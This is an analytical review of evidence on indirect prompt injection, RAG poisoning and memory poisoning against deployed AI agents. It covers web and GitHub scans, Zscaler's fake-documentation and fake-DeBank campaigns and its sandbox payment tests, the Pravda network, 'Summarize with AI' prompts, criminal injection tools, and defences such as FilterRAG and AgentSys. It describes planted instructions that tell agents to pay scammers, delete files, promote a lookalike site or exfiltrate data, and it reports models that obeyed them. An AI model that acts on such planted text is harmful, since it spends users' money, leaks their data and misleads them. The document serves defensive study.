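Google's most quoted result is that detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The rise is consistent with growing interest from attackers, but it is weak evidence of a trend. The post gives no absolute numbers, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to dismiss as chance, but it could still mislead if one site with many pages had added an injection. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. At the same rate, a snapshot of 3 billion pages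 would contain 50% more cases than one of 2 billion.

Khodayari and colleagues' data are not enough to settle the question either. They looked up older copies of the affected pages and found that 66% of the copies available from a year earlier already contained an injection. But they started from pages that still had one in October 2025, so they couldn't count injections that had disappeared before then. Injections can disappear quickly; about a third of those in ordinary page elements were gone by January 2026, for example because a job advertisement had closed.

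Google found little sophistication in the attacks. It saw no significant number of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. That may be true, but a phrase search is a poor test of it, because attackers who know the research also know which phrases defenders look for and can avoid them. The search will mostly find careless attackers, pranksters and people who don't mind being found.

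The security company Forcepoint instead looked for individual cases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that Forcepoint's systems flagged using four phrases. One contains full instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, another directs an agent to a donation link, and a third contains a command to delete files. The post doesn't give the number of pages Forcepoint examined, so the ten cases can't show how common such pages are.

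Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but the post gives no evidence that any agent obeyed or that anyone lost money. The payment instruction does show that someone wrote text for an agent able to spend money.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the examples as fairly innocuous. One is text on a blog telling AI systems that summarise it to credit its author. Another is a request for a secret key that also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may belong to a puzzle.

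Sewani takes the same wording on several domains as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition, yet say their data don't show coordination. People can copy a well-known phrase without working together. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

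The two datasets may also overlap. One of Sewani's cases tells AI systems to send users to the website that contains it, and its wording closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on one host. If this is the same site, Sewani counted one case where Khodayari and colleagues, in their larger study, counted more than a thousand.

### Searching for hidden text instead

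Researchers can look for any text that an agent receives but a person doesn't see, which avoids depending on particular phrases. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, did this for 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, where programmers share code and anyone with an account can report a bug. Many projects now have AI agents that read these items, and some of those agents can run commands or use secret keys.

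About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it harmless, such as notes to the people filling in a form. Language models narrowed down these items, and software removed text that came from projects' own templates. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained hidden text for AI agents, or 16 per million.

Of these, 43 (about 2%) were attacks, which the researchers defined as text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. Two-thirds were messages that projects wrote to coordinate their own agents. The rest restricted what agents could do or influenced what they wrote.

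Nakibly and Babo compare their GitHub rate of 16 per million with roughly 13 per million pages on the open web. The web rate comes from dividing all 15,387 injections by Common Crawl's 1.2 billion addresses, but 3,312 of the injections came from Censys and Shodan. Without those, the rate is about 10 per million. The comparison is still loose, because GitHub's total consists largely of instructions for the projects' own agents.

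The GitHub attacks were few, but they show more preparation than most injections on the web. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, such as one that sorts bug reports. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the researchers say appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers must have read those files first. Zenity learned similar details about Copilot by questioning it, but these attackers could find theirs without contacting the agent.

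Fewer than 43 malicious people were behind the 43 attacks. One account posted the same lure in eleven of its own projects. The researchers excluded clearly labelled, harmless security tests but kept tests that sent data to a working collection service, since a real attacker could use the same service. Some of the 43 may therefore have come from other security researchers.

When Nakibly and Babo tried the 43 attacks offline on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any once the researchers had removed the hidden comments, which also removed the instructions in them. This is compatible with the finding that models obeyed more often when they received less of a page's structure, because converting a page to plain text can keep a hidden sentence while losing the signs that it was hidden.

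The researchers also searched one month of GitHub data for 3,721 phrases. Of the 123 candidates left after filtering, 116 were false positives, many of them ordinary English or discussions of security. On Common Crawl, 43% of matches had been real. The same method can therefore produce a much higher share of false positives on a site where many people write about prompt injection.

Language models weren't reliable judges either. Of the items that reached human review, they had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers agreed on only 32. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the models had put in another category. The count of 58,036 pages in *BrowseSafe++* depends on votes by language models, so it is less certain than a count based on full human review. But Chen and colleagues asked only whether a page contained an injection, which may be easier to judge than whether it was an attack.

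### What the counts leave open

Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections in the Common Crawl pages they searched. This is approximately a lower bound on the number of explicit written instructions to AI systems in those pages, since some of the confirmed cases could be errors. There is no upper bound, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed instructions that were disguised, indirect, in unfamiliar words or in languages other than English. They searched only text, so they would also have missed instructions inside images.

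According to Khodayari and colleagues, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised injections from the group's own monitoring data but doesn't estimate how common they are. Language also complicates searches. In 24.4% of the *BrowseSafe++* page pairs, the injection shared no language with the page around it, and it was usually in English on a page in another language. A search limited to English-language pages would miss those English injections, even if it had the right phrases.

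A site can also show one version of a page to an AI agent and another to an archive's crawler. Common Crawl would then store the harmless version, and no search of the archive could find the injection.

The archive omits most social media. It also excludes private mailboxes, company wikis and workplace messages, where the Copilot and Slack AI demonstrations took place. A low rate on public pages therefore doesn't imply a low rate in a shared inbox, where an attacker can write to a chosen victim directly.

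The largest gap in these scans is planted text that contains no instruction. Searching for injection phrases or hidden instructions would not find the false claims in PoisonedRAG or a wrong address for the finance office. A page with the wrong address can be fully visible and look exactly like a genuine one, so a scanner would need the correct address to identify it.

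## Reported campaigns against deployed assistants and agents

A scan of the web can count planted texts, but it usually can't establish who wrote them or why. Investigations of individual campaigns can reveal more about both. The best-documented campaigns involve fraud, propaganda and marketing. Investigators did not identify anyone in these campaigns who lost money because an agent followed instructions in a planted text.

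### Two false websites

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company's researchers found on live websites in mid-2026. One site posed as documentation for a fake Python library. According to the site, developers who met a certain error needed to buy a $3 licence key, either by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. Text hidden from visitors presented the purchase to AI agents as a routine step in fixing the error. Anyone who paid in ether got a fake key.

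The attacker filled the site with search terms, and in Zscaler's example it appeared at the top of the results for the library's name. Ranking first was probably easy, because few other pages would mention a library that doesn't exist. Giving an agent a reason to search for the name is harder. The same attacker had ten GitHub projects that linked to this site and nine similar sites, so an agent working on one of those projects could have come across the name there, though Zscaler does not report that any did. Some of the other sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses, according to the trade publication SC Media.

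The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike web address. Its hidden text described it as the official site and instructed models to rank it first for searches about DeBank, including searches for its login page. The text also instructed them not to mention the word in the address that might have revealed the site was fake. The danger was that an agent would recommend the site to a person, who would then trust it. The site contained no instruction for the agent to pay for anything. Zscaler doesn't describe what happened to people who tried to log in.

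There is little evidence about victims. The cryptocurrency wallet on the documentation site had received payments larger than the site asked for, so Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet in earlier schemes. Card payments would not appear in the wallet. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

### The sandbox tests

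Zscaler then built its own agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it with 26 language models in a sandbox where no real money was at risk. The agent paid for the licence when running on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most vulnerable model in the late-2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues described.

Four of the 26 models paid, but Zscaler doesn't say how many times it tested each one, so the result doesn't show how often attempts succeed. A model that pays half the time would have a 50% chance of passing a single test. Zscaler also set no spending limit, to measure the greatest possible exposure. A product that asks users to confirm each purchase would give them a chance to refuse.

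The test also can't separate the effect of the hidden instructions from that of the false claim. The visible part of the site offered the same licence for sale, so a model might have paid because of the documentation alone. Zscaler doesn't report repeating the test without the hidden text, which would have helped to settle this.

For the false DeBank site, Zscaler removed the payment tools, gave the models the contents of web pages, and asked them which addresses to trust for DeBank.

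| What the model received | Models that trusted the false site |
|---|---|
| The false page and the official DeBank site | None |
| The false page and other web sources, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The false page alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler reports this as two failures among 26 models, but only one model failed in each of the last two set-ups. GPT-5.4 trusted the false page when it had other sources but not when it had the page alone, the opposite of what one would expect if extra sources helped. With so few failures, chance could explain the difference. An ordinary search for DeBank would probably also return the official site, and no model failed when that site was included. The false documentation was the more serious threat because no genuine site existed to contradict it.

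The tests showed that some models would pay if they reached the live site with a payment tool and no limit, but the payments happened only in the sandbox. Zscaler nonetheless concludes that the tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact".

### Propaganda without instructions

Planted text can also steer an assistant just by making claims. The main example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month.

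The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, argued that the network was probably writing for AI systems rather than people, which it called "LLM grooming". In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, members of the project referred more cautiously to a "potential intent". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, said it had confirmed that the network deliberately targeted chatbots. The network's tiny readership and heavy search optimisation fit that explanation, but they would also fit a cheap automated operation that tried and failed to attract human readers.

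False articles can reach a chatbot through its training data or through a web search it runs when a user asks a question. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's content in Common Crawl, the archive used in the web scans, which is early evidence for the training route. Links in a chatbot's answer are better evidence of retrieval, and two audits in early 2025 counted them. NewsGuard conducted one, and the other appeared in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), an academic reply that disputed NewsGuard's conclusions.

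| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in 3 styles | 13 questions, each put to each chatbot 8 times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The audits found fairly similar rates of chatbots linking to the network, but their rates of false answers differed much more, probably in part because the audits were designed differently. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a "malign actor" trying to generate misinformation, and some of these included instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions.

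NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each style of prompt, so readers can't tell how much the malign prompts raised the total. But when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters from a Ukrainian battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots still repeated the false story as fact.

The 33.55% rate of false answers is a poor measure of the Pravda network's own influence. It corresponds to 151 answers, but only 56 answers linked to the network, including some that refuted the claim. At least 95 of the false answers therefore contained no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, and others may have found the same stories elsewhere, since the network doesn't write its own.

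### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links mainly to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. They asked three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers linked to the network. All 34 links appeared in answers to ten narrow questions, five of which came from NewsGuard. Copilot supplied 28 of the links and Grok supplied six.

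Chatbots linked to the network to support a false claim in only four answers. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 false answers but never linked to the network, so its errors may have had another cause.

This pattern fits the laboratory results on retrieval. Chang and colleagues found that planted text had to score higher than the fifth-best legitimate document to be retrieved. In a data void, that fifth-best document may score very low, which would let a false article about biological laboratories in Armenia reach the model without optimisation.

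It is less clear whether the data-void explanation rules out manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce links on every kind of topic, and that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure stories instead of translating everything it could find. The second argument is weak, because a propagandist who can't predict what people will ask might publish on as many subjects as possible so that some articles fill voids. An invented story also creates a new void, which lasts at least until someone debunks it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't entirely dismiss deliberate targeting. Their findings help predict which questions are vulnerable, but don't show what the network's owners intended.

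Later studies support the same conclusion, though they measured different things. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on topics chosen because they had little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their 128 answers. The figure includes "contested" claims as well as false ones, so it is not a rate of factual error.

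In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested four chat assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the rated sources they cited had low credibility. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 averaged 14 and 20 sources per conversation, and about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site, even though better sources were available. On the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of the disinformation sources were Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network.

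Publishing many articles does not guarantee much influence. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found the network had published more than 800,000 articles in German, but chatbots named it as a source in only two of 30 queries. Thirty queries are too few to estimate reliably how often chatbots cite the network.

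In a study published in July 2026, the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 stories from a different Russian organisation, which is under EU sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6% of answers used the organisation's material in a way that could spread its propaganda, and 52% rejected or refuted the false claims. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. The objection is fair for ChatGPT. All these audits chose questions about known propaganda, so their results don't measure how often ordinary users receive it.

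### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants now have a memory, which stores facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Some companies try to add themselves to this memory through a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

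Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies while reviewing 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. The companies were legitimate businesses in finance, health, legal services and other fields, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts tried to store a full advertisement in the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that their makers promote as a way to get more citations from AI systems.

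The buttons fit the usual definition of indirect prompt injection poorly, because the instruction arrives as the user's own message rather than in a web page the assistant retrieves. A model that perfectly separated user instructions from retrieved data could still obey it, since the text would be among the user instructions. However, the visitor asked only for a summary and may never have read the rest of the prompt.

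Microsoft's evidence shows that companies are trying this, but doesn't include a success rate. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It invented its most alarming example, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned recommendation. Because the sample consists of links in email, it doesn't measure how many websites have such buttons or how many visitors click them.

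### Where optimisation ends

Businesses have long adapted their websites to rank higher in search engines. Generative engine optimisation means adapting them so that AI systems use them more often. Much of it is harmless. A company that writes a clear page answering a common question makes its text easier to retrieve, and the user may get a better answer. The technical work can closely resemble retrieval content crafting, so the method alone isn't enough to identify an attack.

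Two other properties are more useful: whether the text is accurate, and whether it tries to direct the model.

| Text | Accurate? | Directs the model? | Still affects later conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear, truthful product page | Yes | No | No |
| The seller's text in Wang and colleagues' experiments | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| A prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button | Varies | Yes | Yes, if the assistant stores it |
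| A Pravda article that makes a false claim | No | No | No |
| The false DeBank site | No | Yes | No, unless the agent stores it |

A company with a "Summarize with AI" button, like the seller in those experiments, has no authority to direct a customer's assistant, so its prompts are injections even when the company is respectable and its advice is good. The Pravda articles may do more harm, but they are not injections.

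Some cases are hard to classify. A visible line asking AI systems to credit an article's author is an instruction to the model, but a human editor might reasonably credit the author anyway. Such requests matter more when they work against the user. Secretly changing an assistant's later recommendations plainly does, because the user loses the independent advice they think they are getting.

Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which keeps showing users advertisements they never knowingly accepted. CSO Online's *Companies are using ‘Summarize with AI’ to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) calls it "currently legal", a journalist's description rather than a court ruling.

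Carl Miller, a researcher at Demos, told reporters that optimisation firms were quickly developing abilities that hostile actors could use, though he said the firms were not waging information wars for governments. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), an account of the same study, gives the example of false material placed on sites that look trustworthy, which Demos calls "RAG poisoning".

### Injection tools for sale

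In 2026, the trade press reported that criminals were selling tools for indirect prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) and *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) both rely on one primary source, *Notes from Underground*, by the email security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint had watched closed criminal forums and found advertisements for tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

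The calendar tool differs most from ordinary phishing. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings could then read the planted instructions without the recipient doing anything, much as Copilot indexed Zenity's unopened email. The example that Proofpoint published was meant to make the assistant upload financial data and then delete the instructions.

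Proofpoint calls the techniques "still experimental" and says it has not seen hidden instructions of this kind in regular or large-scale use. It also doubts whether an agent would process one of the PDF examples as the attacker intended. An advertisement for a tool doesn't prove that the tool works or has any buyers, and Proofpoint reports no victims.

One explanation, which Proofpoint suspects is right, is that criminals have little reason to adopt these tools while deceiving people remains so effective. If so, attacks could increase quickly once enough companies give agents access to money and files, because the tools would already exist. Proofpoint expects this growth, but its evidence does not show when it might happen.

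Researchers at Sophos, another security company, also found growing interest in AI on criminal forums, including advertisements for prompt engineers since January 2026. They report that only a limited number of criminals currently use generative AI in their toolkits. That finding covers criminals who use AI themselves, for example to write phishing messages, so it is little evidence of how many are preparing to attack other people's agents.

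### Why vendors' reports need care

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Zscaler lists its product's detection name for the sites, and its *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) presented the findings to executives under the heading "AI Agents Are Getting Phished". Microsoft's report includes searches that customers can run in its Defender products. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) announced the NewsGuard audit in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, on a web page where readers had to fill in a form to download the report and could ask about working with the company.

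A company's commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases it publishes and how it describes them than to make its observations false. Zscaler published the addresses of the sites, so other researchers could examine them. It doesn't say how many websites it examined to find its two campaigns, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

Statements that weaken a vendor's sales pitch deserve more weight. Proofpoint would benefit if customers believed that injection attacks were already widespread, yet it says it hasn't seen them at scale. Likewise, Zscaler reports that 22 of the 26 models it tested did not pay.

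Secondhand accounts can omit such qualifications. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, claims that the two campaigns Zscaler described resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler reported none. Another entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), refers to more than 50 companies, apparently mistaking Microsoft's count of prompts for its count of companies. The monitor labels both summaries as AI-generated and says they don't represent the OECD's official views, but anyone who counts incidents from the database could still repeat the errors.

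Published reports can also understate the harm. A company may not notice a $3 charge among its software expenses, and if it does, it has little reason to announce that its agent paid a scammer. A person who follows a biased recommendation may never learn that someone planted it. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that no one was harmed, particularly for small payments and commercial recommendations.

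## Why the preparation is hard to see, and where it can be detected

An organisation usually cannot observe an attacker preparing the planted text that its agent later follows. Zenity, for example, refined its email on a separate copy of Copilot. The organisation's systems first handle the text when it arrives or when an agent fetches it. By then the attacker has finished writing and testing it, and it may look much like any other document.

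### Who can see each stage

The table lists the stages of an attack in chronological order. It shows who could inspect the data at each stage, based on where the data goes, but not how often anyone notices the attack.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Who could observe it | What the target organisation could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | Reads documentation and writes the text | The provider of any AI model that helps with the writing | At most, visits to its own public pages |
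| Private testing | Tries drafts on the attacker's own account | The product's vendor and the providers of its models | Nothing |
| Publication | Puts up a web page or sends an email | Web hosts, search engines and mail services | An email as it arrives, but a web page only if someone looks for it |
| Indexing | Waits | Whoever runs the index | The text, its source and its arrival date, if the organisation runs the index |
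| Retrieval | Waits | Whoever runs the agent | The user's question and the passages that the search returned |
| Action | Receives money or data, or influences an answer | The agent's operator, the user and sometimes a bank | Tool calls, sent messages and payments |

Attackers can hide their testing from the target only if they can get a similar agent elsewhere, which the attacker in the support-inbox case could not. MITRE recommends that companies control access to their production models, partly so that attackers can't check whether an attack works. That could help a company with its own agent, but not a company that uses a product anyone can buy.

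When an agent searches the open web, the organisation deploying it doesn't run the search index. The organisation first encounters a malicious page when the agent retrieves it, seconds before the agent might act on it.

An organisation has much more time to detect an attack planted in a mailbox, but it may not use that time. Suppose a malicious email arrives in January, nobody asks the question it answers until June, and the company deletes its mail-server logs after 90 days. When the attack works, the email is still in the index, but the company no longer has the record of how it got there.

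### What ATT&CK, D3FEND and ATLAS offer

Preparation for ordinary cyberattacks is also hard to see. MITRE's *PRE Matrix* lists the preparatory techniques in ATT&CK, 12 for reconnaissance and 9 for resource development, and describes them as taking place outside the victim's environment. In ATLAS, prompt crafting and retrieval content crafting both belong to resource development.

MITRE's *Pre-compromise* (2020), the ATT&CK entry on defences at this stage, describes nearly every technique as hard to stop with preventive controls, because the attacker's behaviour is outside the scope of a company's defences. These techniques include SEO poisoning, in which attackers manipulate search rankings to bring people to a malicious page. It is the closest technique on the list to writing a page for an agent to find.

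For most reconnaissance techniques, MITRE also says that companies should limit what outsiders can learn. For an agent, this could mean not publishing the names of its tools or the layout of its prompt. An open-source project would struggle to do this because its workflow files are public. A company also can't hide the details of a commercial assistant that anyone can buy and question.

MITRE also recommends monitoring for lookalike web addresses, checking that email comes from the domain it claims, and following threat intelligence, which is shared information about attackers and their methods. Monitoring for lookalike addresses might have found the false DeBank site, but DeBank would have had to do it, not the companies whose agents might visit. Email checks can expose a forged supplier address, but a message sent from the attacker's own domain passes them. These recommendations are for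 cyberattacks in general, and the entry includes no tests of how well they work against planted text.

D3FEND is a companion catalogue of defensive techniques. It connects attacks to defences through the digital artifacts that both involve, such as files or network traffic. In August 2026, the D3FEND entries for the two techniques, MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* and *Retrieval Content Crafting*, listed no artifacts. Both entries included a request for readers to contribute some, so the gap may only mean that the catalogue is unfinished.

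MITRE's *attack mitigations* suggests decoys for the pre-compromise stage in general. A decoy is a fake system or file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any contact with it is suspicious. A company could set up a fake assistant and watch who questions it. This might catch an attacker who probes the company directly, but not one who tests drafts on a private account.

Of the 18 ATLAS mitigations numbered M0019 to M0036, MITRE links none to prompt crafting and only one, guardrails, to retrieval content crafting. Guardrails are software that checks what enters and leaves a model. MITRE advises using them to reject retrieved content that is untrusted, malicious, irrelevant or unsupported. This mitigation therefore takes effect only at retrieval, perhaps months after the attacker finished preparing the content.

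Text that an attacker writes to answer the user's question will pass a relevance check. Checking whether its claims are supported is more promising, but this requires a trusted source to compare them with. A company may have such a source for suppliers' bank details but not for most other subjects.

In July 2026, MITRE added red-teaming to the list. For RAG poisoning, testers put controlled malicious or misleading content into the sources a system indexes, then improve whichever checks failed. A company that did this could also measure how long the content went unnoticed and which questions caused the system to retrieve it. Those results would be more useful to the company than a success rate from another lab's tests.

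### Why a planted text looks ordinary

A search returns a document because it resembles the question, and the same resemblance makes a document useful. In the train fare example, the wiki page with the false address for the finance office has the same subject, vocabulary and layout as a genuine page, and it contains no instruction for an injection detector to find.

Planted instructions give a detector more evidence, but ordinary business documents are full of instructions too. Manuals include directions on which buttons to press, and colleagues email each other to ask for files. The wording alone often doesn't show whether the source has any authority over the agent.

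A planted text, such as an indexed email, also does nothing until a search returns it, so monitoring the agent's behaviour won't reveal it before then. Malicious software, by contrast, has to run to do harm, and security tools can look for what it does.

False RAG entry injection makes a planted text harder to trace. In the Copilot demonstration, part of the email was labeled as an excerpt from a separate document. The model read it as a second document, but the database held only the email, so an administrator looking for that document would find nothing to delete. According to MITRE, the attacker may also be able to fake the document's title, author and creation date, so these details in an answer could send an investigator to the wrong place.

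A monitoring tool that checks only the list of records and their owners would miss a false document hidden in this way, but one that reads the full text could look for the label, which few ordinary emails would contain. MITRE's claim that the technique bypasses data monitoring tools is therefore too broad.

To remove the false entry, the administrator has to find the record that contains it, delete or edit that record, and update the index. This is easy if the record is an email the attacker sent, but it takes more care if someone has inserted the false entry into a long, genuine document that staff still need.

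### False alarms in a large index

Even a good detector struggles when planted texts are rare. Suppose an index holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10 are planted. A detector catches 95% of planted texts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It will flag 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 planted texts on average, or about 10, and 0.01 × 999,990 genuine ones, or about 10,000. The chance that a flagged document is planted is

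9.5 / (9.5 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.00095, or about 0.1%.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need more than eight working weeks to check them all. The reviewer would have to recognise the planted texts among thousands of harmless ones, after weeks of finding almost nothing.

Catching every planted text would add only half a true alarm on average, so the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine document in 105,000. Some real searches have had similar trouble with false matches. In the phrase search of GitHub, for example, nearly all the remaining candidates were harmless.

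A larger share of alarms is real if the detector checks only what the agent retrieves. In the earlier example, staff ask 1,000 questions in a week, and five of them bring up a planted text about train fares. If the search returns five passages per question, the detector checks 5,000 passages, of which five are planted. It flags nearly all five, along with about 50 genuine passages, so about one alarm in 12 is real.

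The company may not need a reviewer at this point, because software can drop the flagged passages. A false alarm then deprives a user of one genuine passage. If errors are independent, about 5% of questions lose at least one genuine passage. The missing passage may matter little, or it may have held the only correct answer.

In practice, the errors will be correlated. A detector that mistakes one set of written procedures for an attack will probably flag similar ones every time they appear. An administrator could reduce false alarms by approving those documents in advance, but the approval should lapse when someone edits the document. Otherwise, an attacker could add text to it after approval.

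Checking at retrieval leaves planted texts in the index until a query retrieves them. An organisation can also check the full index, with a stricter threshold for raising alarms so that reviewers get a manageable number.

### Filtering retrieved passages by their words

*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that works at this stage against PoisonedRAG, the attack that plants a false answer to a particular question. The researchers noticed that PoisonedRAG's texts contain many words related to both the question and the false answer, whereas genuine passages usually cover a wider range of material.

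Their filter, FilterRAG, gives each retrieved passage and the user's question to a small language model, which generates an answer. The filter then counts how often the passage uses words close in meaning to those in the question or the answer, and divides that count by the number of different words in the passage. A passage with 50 different words that uses related words 15 times scores 0.3. The filter removes passages that score 0.2 or more. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines this score with other statistics in a trained classifier.

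The table gives the results with GPT-3.5. Each cell shows the attack success rate, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

| Question set | No planted texts | Planted texts, no filter | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8.0% (91.3%) | 94.0% (4.2%) | 8.2% (88.1%) | 9.0% (90.3%) |
| MS MARCO | 6.0% (85.9%) | 82.0% (16.0%) | 9.0% (82.0%) | 6.0% (85.1%) |
| Natural Questions | 1.0% (83.1%) | 88.0% (10.8%) | 3.0% (75.6%) | 2.0% (81.1%) |

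The success rate in the first column is above zero because the model's response sometimes contained the attacker's chosen answer even without planted text. On HotpotQA, FilterRAG therefore removed almost all of the attack's effect. It also removed some genuine passages, so accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 7.5 percentage points compared with the clean system.

The threshold determines how the filter trades one error for the other. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, a threshold of 0.1 reduced the attack success rate to 5% but left only 62.4% of answers correct. At 0.2, the attack succeeded 9% of the time and 84% of answers were correct. At 0.5, the filter let most planted texts through and the attack success rate rose to 54%.

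Edemacu and colleagues conclude that performance came within 0.2% of the original system. The 0.2% figure matches the change in attack success on HotpotQA, but not the accuracy figures. With Llama 3 on MS MARCO, accuracy fell from 66.7% without planted texts to 50.9% with FilterRAG.

The test was also much easier than screening a real index. For each question, the researchers had the search return two planted texts and two clean ones, and the system needed only two passages to write its answer. With half the passages planted, about 99% of the alarms from the detector in the base-rate example would be correct. The researchers chose the equal split to study the filter under controlled conditions and acknowledge that the proportion varies in practice. But the results don't show how many genuine passages the filter would remove from a company's index, where planted texts are rare.

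The filter was tested only against PoisonedRAG, so the results give little evidence of how it would perform against CorruptRAG, which plants a single text that disputes the correct answer, or against planted instructions. A well-written answer to a common question might also score high, because it also concentrates on the question and its answer.

### Detectors, permission limits and isolation

Other defences deal with planted instructions. Injection detectors are classifiers that flag suspicious text before the agent reads it. Permission limits restrict which tools an agent can use and how. Isolation designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions.

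In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared examples of each on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and also measured how many of the users' own tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Type | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 6.84% | 40.64% | 23.98% |
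| PIGuard | Detector | 0.85% | 43.33% | 16.38% |
| Progent | Permission limits | 7.17% | 63.42% | 47.04% |
| CaMeL | Isolation | 0.00% | 29.97% | 33.39% |
| AgentSys | Isolation | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

PIGuard stopped nearly every attack, but even when there was no attack, the agent failed about a third of the tasks it would have completed without it. Under attack, the agent completed only 16% of tasks. An attacker who only wants to stop an agent from working could therefore benefit from a detector that discards useful text along with the injection. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge, in reviewing earlier work, that attackers have defeated many filters by adapting to them.

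AgentSys, the design that the researchers propose, tries to keep the agent useful while isolating it. In the train fare example, it would work roughly like this:

- Before it sees any search results, the main agent lists the information it needs, such as a link to the form and the address of the finance office.
- A temporary worker agent reads the wiki pages. It doesn't receive the user's request or the main agent's history.
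- The worker returns only the requested items as structured data, and the main agent never reads the pages themselves.
- If the worker tries to use a tool that could change something, such as sending an email, another model checks the attempt. That model sees the user's request and a record of tool calls, but not the wiki pages.
- If the checker refuses, the system removes apparent instructions from the pages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

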